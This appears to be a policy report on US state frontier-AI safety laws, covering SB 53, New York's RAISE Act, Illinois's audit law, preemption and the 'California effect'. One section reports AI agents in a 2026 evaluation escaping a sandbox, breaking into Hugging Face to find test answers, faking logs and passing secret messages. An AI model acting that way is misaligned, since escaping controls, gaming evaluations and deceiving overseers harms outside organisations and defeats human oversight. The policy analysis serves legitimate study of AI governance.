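The best predictor of whether a state rule survived is whether Congress acted. State rules have so far lost every time it did, including in Vermont, which had two years of success in court before the national standard became law. When an agency acted alone, the result depended on whether Congress had given it power over the subject. California's car standards were more vulnerable because they needed federal permission, but the states that regulated mortgages needed no permission and lost anyway.

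Industry pressure explains less than it first appears to. Internet providers wanted to be rid of state rules as much as email marketers did, but the marketers won a statute, while the providers had only an agency's decision to rely on. Carmakers' positions also changed the outcome. Five of them worked with California after 2019, but Toyota, General Motors and others lobbied for relief before Congress acted in 2025. An industry that wants a national rule threatens state law mainly when it can win over Congress. Six outcomes are too few to separate these influences confidently, particularly since Congress seldom preempts state law unless a large industry asks it to.

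Whether a state law survives also depends on the wording of the federal law. Washington's spam law survived because Congress exempted state rules against deception from preemption, and a similar exception in a federal AI statute would protect much of what state attorneys general do under consumer protection law.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

State AI safety laws most resemble SB 822. California needed no waiver to pass SB 53, and no federal agency has general authority over frontier models. If courts follow *ACA Connects*, an agency could not preempt SB 53 merely by announcing that it prefers light regulation. An agency with power over some use of AI might still displace state rules on that use, as the Comptroller did with state rules for banks.

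The resemblance is weaker in other respects. AI companies have a better argument for a national rule than internet providers did, because a developer trains one model for the whole country, while a provider can treat its Californian customers differently. California also copied net neutrality rules that the FCC had already written and defended in court, and its car standards draw on decades of work by a specialist regulator. Biden's order gave the states less to build on, namely a computing threshold and a short reporting duty.

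Delay would also do more damage in AI. Pollution builds up gradually, so stricter standards later can make up for some of a two-year lapse, but no later standard could reverse a disaster caused by an AI model. Developers also release new models every few months, so several generations would come out before a law took effect if enforcement began more than two years after passage, as it did with SB 822.

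Congress replaced the state spam and food-labeling laws with national rules, whereas the AI moratorium that the House passed in 2025 would have suspended state laws without setting a safety standard in their place. The Senate's 99–1 vote against a moratorium suggests that a ban without a replacement standard is hard to pass, which favors the states. A modest national standard that barred states from setting stricter rules, closer to the CAN-SPAM Act, would be a more serious threat to the hedge.

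## California's SB 53 and its first year

California had no detailed federal rules on frontier AI to copy, so it based SB 53 on the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, and convened a group of researchers to advise on an alternative. They published the report in June 2025. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, used SB 53 to carry out the report's recommendations, and Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025.

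SB 53 is formally named the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. In an analysis written before the bill passed, California Assembly staff called it "light-touch" and narrower than SB 1047, with transparency as its main tool. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025), the governor promised that the law would protect public safety while helping the state innovate.

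### Who the law covers

The act, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A "large" frontier developer, which has heavier duties, is one that had more than $500 million in revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year. Only large developers face the act's civil penalties, so a smaller one that hid an incident would break the law but owe no fine under it.

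The duties address catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage, and the definition excludes lawful federal government activity.

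### What developers must do

| Duty | Who has it | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Review yearly; publish material changes within 30 days | The public |
| Basic transparency report | All frontier developers | At or before a model's release | The public |
| Summary of risk assessments for a new model | Large frontier developers | At or before a model's release | The public |
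| Summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |

The framework, the most important of these, must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, reduces the danger, secures unreleased model weights and uses outside assessors. The act lets developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards and later weaken them, as long as they publish the revised framework with a justification. But they must comply with the framework they have published and may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance.

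Companies can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

The Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, receives the incident reports. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results;
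- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens during an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

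The act also protects whistleblowers. A frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with officers and directors each quarter. If a whistleblower sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

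Civil penalties depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for them. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue.

SB 53 gives government less information about individual models than the federal reporting duty that Trump revoked. Biden's order required companies to hand over training plans and red-team test results, while California receives summaries. But much of what SB 53 requires is public, and the law also obliges a company to follow its own safety plan, which Biden's reporting duty did not.

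### The "trust but verify" approach

The California Report first outlined the reasoning behind SB 53, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) explains it. Because AI changes quickly, a legislature that acts early may lock in a bad rule, but waiting for evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so under this approach the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it. Public bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better rules.

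SB 53 has much more detailed provisions for trusting developers' disclosures than for verifying them. The act itself gives no state agency the power to test a model or demand the full assessment behind a developer's summary. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement to meet opponents' objections, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly.

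SB 53 includes a provision that lets developers meet its incident-reporting requirements by following a federal standard. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its incident-reporting rules are at least roughly as strict as California's. If a developer declares that it will follow the designated standard, the state treats it as complying with California's reporting rules. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops meeting the conditions. The provision does not cover frameworks or transparency reports.

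This is a sensible design for a hedge because companies would avoid reporting twice while a good federal rule was in force, and the state duty would return if the rule lapsed. A developer that broke the designated federal standard would also violate California law, so the state's attorney general could sue even if federal officials had stopped enforcing it. The drawback is that the federal rule need not require companies to send reports to California, so the state could lack information until something went wrong. The provision currently has little to apply to, because Congress has passed no general AI safety law.

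Other clauses make the act easier to displace. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, so a federal agency could try to use contract terms to shield a company from it. The act also cancels any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco would have no such ordinance to fall back on if SB 53 were displaced.

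### Whether the compute threshold still fits

SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold taken from Biden's 2023 executive order. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. Some of the most capable models in the world may therefore fall outside the law's definition.

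SB 53 counts the operations used in the original training run together with those used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. For example, a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and then given 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning has a total of 1.1 × 10^26, which makes it a frontier model even though neither stage crosses the threshold alone. If Kaplan's figures leave out part of this total, SB 53 covers more Claude models than his statement suggests.

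The definition does not explicitly cover computing used for abandoned experiments, for generating synthetic training data, or for training a larger model whose outputs become training data for a smaller one. A developer that relied heavily on such methods might build a very capable model that stayed below the threshold.

Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer, because a company needs to have trained only one model above the threshold and Kaplan was describing most of Anthropic's models, not all of them. But nearly all the act's duties apply only to frontier models, so the act would not require Anthropic to apply a framework, publish a transparency report or report an incident for a Claude model below the threshold. Anthropic could do all of these voluntarily, but it could also stop. The exception is the whistleblower chapter, which covers dangers from a frontier developer's general-purpose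 models of any size.

Fixing the threshold will take new legislation. An early version of the bill let the attorney general change which developers it covered by regulation, but legislators removed this power too, according to the California Assembly analysis. Instead, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and send recommendations to the legislature, the first by January 1, 2027. The act directs the department to favor definitions that developers can apply before training begins and that outsiders can check. Those criteria make it harder to replace the computing-power threshold with a test of a model's capabilities, although such a test would track the danger more closely.

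### The first alleged violation

When the legislature passed SB 53, it found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. The law's main contribution was to make the promises in them enforceable, and a dispute over one of those promises began within six weeks of the law taking effect.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework called for extra safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if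 a model could also work independently for long periods, which it said this one could not. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure that kind of autonomy and relied on proxy tests and expert judgment.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets". The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

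The dispute exposes a weakness in any law that enforces promises companies write for themselves. Vague promises are harder to break, so the threat of a penalty may encourage companies to write them. The act excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. A court would therefore have to decide what OpenAI's wording required.

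SB 53 also lets companies weaken or drop their promises if they explain the change. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cited an assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The assessment found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels.

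### Why the 2026 agent incidents fell outside the law

The most serious test of SB 53 came in July 2026, during an OpenAI evaluation of its models' hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off the models' usual safety filters and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only outside link was a service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, using stolen credentials among other methods. According to OpenAI, they were looking for the answers to the evaluation. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing.

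The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that about 700 agents joined the attack, and that some had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Yet at a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

The definition of a critical safety incident explains why. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, which excludes most loss-of-control incidents, and nobody reported damage near $1 billion. The remaining category is deception of the developer, which faked logs seem to fit well, but the act excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED concluded that this exclusion covered OpenAI's test.

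That reading is open to question. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, and the exclusion applies only to tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. A prosecutor could argue that the exclusion did not apply, but would then have to show that the agents' behavior demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase the act does not define. The developer is the first to decide whether its own incident meets that standard, and it has an interest in concluding that it does not.

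The main obstacle to reporting is that the act usually requires physical injury or enormous damage. The state therefore gets little warning from near misses, the incidents most useful for preventing a disaster. The models' unreleased status was not the obstacle, because the state's reporting form must ask whether an incident involved a model's internal use. Legislators evidently expected some reports about models that the public could not yet use.

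The Hugging Face incident was one of several. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their systems had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers, and Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. SB 53 did not cover those incidents either, according to Mission Local.

Public records don't show how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will not start publishing anonymized totals until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

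OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California in August to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposal, which would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for serious incidents. The proposal defines these as conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover the Hugging Face attack without requiring an injury. But it might miss an escape that harmed no outside organization, even if agents took over parts of the developer's own network.

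### Enforcement by another route

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and served it with an investigative subpoena around the start of October, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued in November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. It also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems, and that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

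The complaint's first page cites California's unfair competition law and public nuisance statute but not SB 53. The omission is awkward because SB 53 penalizes something close to a company's failure to follow its own safety policies. But SB 53 enforces only a company's published catastrophic-risk framework, while unfair competition and nuisance claims can rest on a wider range of conduct.

The investigation also shows how little information SB 53 guarantees. Bonta used general investigative powers to obtain the figure of more than 80 losses of control, and he complains that OpenAI has otherwise supplied mostly public material and redacted messages. The suit is at an early stage, and these remain the state's allegations. Still, California had an older, broader law to use when SB 53 did not apply.

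### Critics and defenders

Critics' main complaint is that SB 53 has no systematic verification. The law requires a company to describe its approach to outside assessment, but not to commission any. Outside researchers were able to investigate OpenAI's escaped agents only because the company allowed it, on terms it helped to set. The research groups METR and Redwood Research could examine only 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company had investigated and repaired its failures, Mission Local reported.

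The whistleblower rules are also narrow, covering only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who notices a danger may not qualify, and contractors are excluded because they are not employees. Other employees have California's general whistleblower protection, but it applies only to reports of lawbreaking. SB 53 permits so much that an alarming practice may break no law, and employees would need the extra protection most in that situation.

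Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident, and Calvin argues that it would have let the state start on mandatory audits earlier. Neither claim is easy to test, because SB 1047 never took effect. Wiener also defends SB 53. He told KQED that he had worked with Newsom to write a bill that was "meaningful and impactful" and that the governor would sign, which suggests that the realistic alternative in 2025 was no law.

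State officials defend the law's limited scope. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the legislature did not intend to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. This makes sense because a small office notified of every minor intrusion could miss the serious ones, but it does not justify excluding an attack in which hundreds of escaped agents broke into another company. Newsom's office said the law is designed to be updated as threats change.

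Singer and colleagues take a similar view, calling SB 53 a "critical first step". They want California to build up independent evaluation, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. The report's contributors have unusual access to people on several sides of the issue. One writer has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an advisory group member has moved to OpenAI. SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, so any gaps in it may spread to other states.

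### California's response in late 2026

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that address the lack of verification. SB 813 creates a system for certifying independent organizations that can review AI models for safety risks and recommend fixes. AB 1405 sets standards of independence, transparency and integrity for AI auditors. The governor's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) summarizes this legislation but does not mention any requirement that developers hire a verifier. If the state later made reviews compulsory, certification would at least give it a supply of qualified reviewers.

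Newsom issued that order on September 18. In it, he blames "inaction by Congress" for making state action necessary, and cites apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI as well as agents that defeated companies' security protocols. *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026) lists a "kill switch" for AI among the order's aims. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed two years earlier, included both outside audits and a kill switch. The order also directs state agencies to develop new safety plans (Kuang, *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans*, CalMatters, in Lost Coast Outpost, 2026).

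Two months later the governor's office released its next steps, on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Making them binding on private companies would probably require the legislature to act. It would also require a willing governor, and Newsom's final term ends in January 2027. His successor could revoke the executive order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's, but could not repeal SB 53 alone.

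In early December, Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill to strengthen safeguards and impose "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. The bill would go much further than SB 53, which lets companies develop models as fast as they like if they publish a safety plan and follow it. A speed limit would restrict development itself, which would greatly strengthen the objection that California is deciding what other Americans can use.

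## New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law

SB 53 had no backup in other states throughout 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act take effect on January 1, 2027. If California repealed SB 53 after that, developers would still have duties in two other large states. But both laws copy most of their text from SB 53, so some of what could disable California's law would disable all three.

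### The bill New York first passed

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025, according to Berman and Oberfield (2025), more than three months before Newsom signed California's SB 53. The version it passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model committing a crime without meaningful human intervention. SB 53 has no such rule, so a company that finds its model dangerous may still release it if it discloses a summary of its assessment and its own framework allows the release.

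The bill also classified companies by their spending, whereas SB 53 uses revenue. A large developer was one that had trained a frontier model and spent a total of more than $100 million on computing power to train such models. This would have covered a start-up with rich investors and no sales. It would also have covered Chinese companies with lower revenue, as City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) pointed out. The bill also applied to some models below the usual computing threshold, if they were made by distillation (using a larger model or its outputs to train a smaller one) and the computing cost more than $5 million.

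The bill's definition of a safety incident was much broader than California's. Developers had 72 hours to report events such as a model acting autonomously without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which California did not consider reportable, would probably have met this definition, because OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into another company. If signed in December 2025, the bill would have taken effect 90 days later, by the end of March, before the attack.

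### Governor Hochul's rewrite

In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul sent legislators a draft that crossed out the entire RAISE Act and replaced it with text nearly identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). New York governors can sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will amend it the following year, which gives them a strong negotiating position. Hochul signed the act that month on that understanding.

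Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Her objection was reasonable because the bill never defined an "unreasonable" risk, and a developer might have learned only in court that it had misjudged one. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reported that she also wanted New York and California to share a "unified benchmark".

Some supporters of the original bill blamed industry pressure. Lapowsky reports in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had spent more than $300,000 that year opposing AI regulation in New York. A political committee funded by the same firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also released an advertisement attacking Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the bill's two sponsors, who was running for Congress. The American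 Prospect reported that Ron Conway, an investor who had opposed the bill for months, and Tech:NYC, an industry association, had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. But Bores had also held one, which raised $250,000 for her campaign, and Hochul's spokesperson denied that donations affected her decisions.

Legislators won back part of what Hochul's draft removed. They restored the 72-hour deadline, added an oversight office, and required developers to describe their safety measures "in detail". They gave up the ban on unsafe releases, the spending test, the distillation rule and the broad definition of an incident. They also gave up most of the penalties, which had been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final amendments delayed the law until 2027. Hochul signed them on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency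 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Senator Andrew Gounardes, the other sponsor, still called the result the strongest law in the country. That was defensible in December 2025, though the law was only slightly stronger than SB 53. One of Lapowsky's sources had said there was little difference between signing Hochul's draft and vetoing the bill, because California already imposed the same duties on the same companies. That criticism is fair if the law was meant to add new protections, but weaker if it was meant as a hedge.

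### What RAISE will require from 2027

The amended act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes its main definitions from SB 53 almost word for word. It applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. It imposes the same duties as SB 53 to publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and summarize risks from internal use. As in California, the attorney general can seek penalties only from large developers.

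New York requires developers to describe in detail how they "handle" each risk, while California requires them to describe how they "approach" it. The sponsors fought for this wording, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two laws' required frameworks as identical. No court has yet said whether the difference matters. New York's wording might help a prosecutor facing a company that made vague promises.

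The 72-hour deadline starts when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore cannot wait until it has finished investigating to report. However, the act copies SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, so the Hugging Face attack would probably fall outside it too.

The new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of New York's banking and insurance regulator, the Department of Financial Services, may be able to narrow this gap. It can write regulations and consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. It could perhaps use this power to ask for information about near misses without waiting for the legislature. No California agency can do this under SB 53. A developer might object that the legislature had already decided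 which incidents companies must report. The power also does not clearly extend to changing the computing threshold, which is set by the statute.

Large developers must register with DIGIT, disclose their major owners and pay a share of the office's costs. These payments should make it less dependent on the state budget. The fine for failing to register is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. For other violations, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one.

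Like California, New York can accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting, but it also requires developers to send the state copies of their federal reports. State officials would therefore still receive the information if federal officials lost interest in it.

New York is building its enforcement staff just before the law takes effect. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reports that Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, on September 21. The office opened registration on November 10. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce RAISE and other AI safety laws, and was still hiring for it.

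### The Illinois audit requirement

Illinois's law went further than New York's and was less contested. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that the Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously in May 2026 and the Senate nearly unanimously. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, the Daily Herald reported. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws of this kind.

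Illinois's main addition to the California model is an independent audit. From January 1, 2028, its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor each year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but it may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the materials on its premises. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish the report, with redactions, and send a copy to the state.

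The audit requirement partly makes up for SB 53's lack of verification. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, an auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have examined whether the company had followed its framework. But the audit tests compliance, so a company that perfectly follows a weak framework would pass. The audit also covers only the part of the act on frameworks and public disclosure. Incident reporting is in a different part, so the auditor need not check whether a company reported its incidents on time.

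Illinois also protects more whistleblowers. Its rules on frontier developers cover the same narrow group of safety staff as California's. But the state's general Whistleblower Act protects any employee who tells a government agency about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the employer has broken no law. SB 315 adds protection for employees who disclose violations of the new act. It is less clear how much these protections would help an employee of a San Francisco developer.

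The Illinois law's requirements for incident reporting, registration and transparency reports start in 2027, but the duty to have a safety framework starts in 2028, along with the audits. Legislators pushed back the date while amending the bill to address concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic and others, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
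|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue of a large developer | More than $500 million | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, from January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
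| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Massachusetts, Michigan and other states

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*, published on October 22, 2026, lists California, New York and Illinois as the states that have enacted frontier AI laws. Legislators in Massachusetts and Michigan have also proposed frontier AI bills, but neither state had enacted one by then, so these bills do not yet add to the hedge against a federal policy reversal.

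Virginia has taken a smaller step with SB 384, a new law that directs officials to study whether independent organizations should verify AI developers' safety (DLA Piper, 2026). If other states copied Illinois's audit requirement, it would no longer depend on one legislature.

### What would remain without SB 53

If California's SB 53 had ceased to apply in 2026, nothing would have replaced it. In 2027, New York's RAISE Act would preserve most of its requirements for developers: the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of internal risk and the ban on misleading statements. It would also require faster incident reports. The Illinois law would duplicate some of these duties at once and the framework a year later. Whistleblower protection would be weakened most, since RAISE has none and the Illinois rules may not cover employees in California.

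The value of the New York and Illinois laws as backups would depend as much on how SB 53 fell as on when. California's legislature has no power over them, so they would survive if it repealed SB 53. They would also survive if a court found a defect specific to California's statute. Neither act contains SB 53's exemption for conflicts with federal contracts, so a federal agency that tried to use that exemption to shield a developer would need a different argument in New York and Illinois.

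A constitutional ruling against the whole approach would be more dangerous. If the Ninth Circuit held that a state may not make developers publish safety frameworks, the decision would not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, which are in the Second and Seventh Circuits. Those courts could disagree, and the other laws might stay in force for years. But developers would immediately use the same reasoning to challenge the nearly identical text of those laws, and a Supreme Court decision would settle the matter for all three states. Severability clauses in the New York and Illinois acts would help only if the courts struck down particular provisions, such as the audit requirement.

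The New York and Illinois laws add almost no protection against Congress, because a single preemption clause could displace every state's law on the same day. Suppose, hypothetically, that there is a 25% chance that Congress or the Supreme Court removes all such laws and, if that does not happen, a 10% chance that each law fails for reasons of its own. SB 53 alone would then survive with a probability of 0.75 × 0.90, or 67.5%. The chance that at least one of the three laws survives would be 0.75 × (1 − 0.10³), or about 75%, and similar laws in more states could not raise it above 75%. If the three laws faced the same overall risk but failed independently of one another, that chance would be about 97%.

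The three laws may also fail to cover some of the most capable models, even if courts and Congress leave the laws intact, because all three use a threshold of 10^26 operations. Illinois's legislators seem to have foreseen part of this problem. Their act encourages, but does not require, developers to report serious incidents involving models below the threshold.

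## Why one state's law can bind developers nationwide

Most Americans live in states with no frontier AI law, so SB 53 protects them only if it changes how developers behave outside California. It could do this because a company that wants Californian customers has to follow the state's rules, and may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to run two versions of its business. Most of the leading American developers are also in California, which has direct power over companies and employees within its borders.

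### The California effect

David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, coined the term "California effect" in 1995 for the spread of strict rules from places like California to places with laxer ones. He told Ma and Woods (2022) that the state's car emission rules were the prime example. *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* (Josephson, 2024) distinguishes two forms. In the *de jure* form, other states pass similar laws, as New York and Illinois did after SB 53. In the *de facto* form, companies follow California's rule even where no law requires it. For instance, California has required warnings on products containing certain toxic chemicals since 1986. Some manufacturers put the label on everything they make, so shoppers in other states see it too.

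The evidence for the effect is mixed. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, studied the cost of states' pollution controls between 1977 and 1994 and found that California had at best a minor influence on other states. But *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* found evidence consistent with the effect in developing countries' car exports to countries with stricter emission standards. These results are compatible because a carmaker cannot sell a dirty car in California, but a dirty factory in Ohio can still ship its goods there. SB 53 is closer to a factory rule than a car rule because it mostly governs how a company manages risk, so the location of developers is especially important.

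Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, worked out when a large market's rules spread without treaties or threats. Her main case was the European Union, but her five conditions apply to California as well:

- **Market size.** Leaving the market must cost a company more than complying.
- **Regulatory capacity.** The government needs the expertise to write rules and the power to punish companies that break them.
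- **Strict standards.** The rule must be stricter than those elsewhere, so that a company following it satisfies the others as well.
- **Inelastic targets.** Whatever the government regulates must be unable to move away. Consumers mostly stay where they are, while capital can leave.
- **Non-divisibility.** Keeping different standards in different places must be illegal, impractical or unprofitable.

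The first four conditions let a government regulate outside companies that sell in its market. Its rule spreads beyond that market only if the fifth also holds.

### Applying the conditions to frontier models

California easily meets the condition on market size. Its economy produced $4.25 trillion in 2025, or 13.8% of the national total, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *California's economy leads again, grows another 5% in 2025* (2026). PPIC, a California research institute, puts Texas at 9% and New York at 8%. Developers sell worldwide, so California's share of their revenue is probably lower than its share of the US economy. Even so, a developer that earned $10 billion a year, a tenth of it in California, would lose $1 billion in annual revenue by leaving, far more than it would spend on writing a safety framework and filing reports.

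Regulatory capacity is California's weakest point. Bradford argues that a government can force companies to adjust only if it can do them significant harm by shutting them out of its market. SB 53 gives California no such power. The company in the example earns a thousand times the law's maximum $1 million fine in California each year, so it has a strong reason to stay in the state but a weaker one to obey SB 53. Other governments have threatened exclusion. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, warned investors that official inquiries could cost it access to some markets and said this had happened before, The Jerusalem Post reported. California would have to seek a court order under an older law, as it has done in its suit against OpenAI.

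SB 53 is stricter than federal law and the laws of most states, but the European Union also regulates frontier models. OpenAI asked Newsom to consider the company compliant with California's requirements because it had signed a voluntary European code, according to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*. Some safety work might therefore continue even if SB 53 disappeared. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes California as stricter in that developers must post their safety frameworks publicly, whereas in Europe they submit them privately to regulators.

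Bradford notes that when governments are strict about different things, a company may end up meeting a combined standard tougher than any single government's. That could happen in 2028, when a large developer will face Illinois's audits, New York's 72-hour deadline and California's whistleblower rules.

Whether a company can offer different versions of its product in different places depends on which stage of development a rule affects. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) explains that a rule is more likely to spread if it forces an "early fork", a change to something fundamental at the start of development, because the company would then have to build and maintain two systems. A change made just before release is much cheaper to confine to one place.

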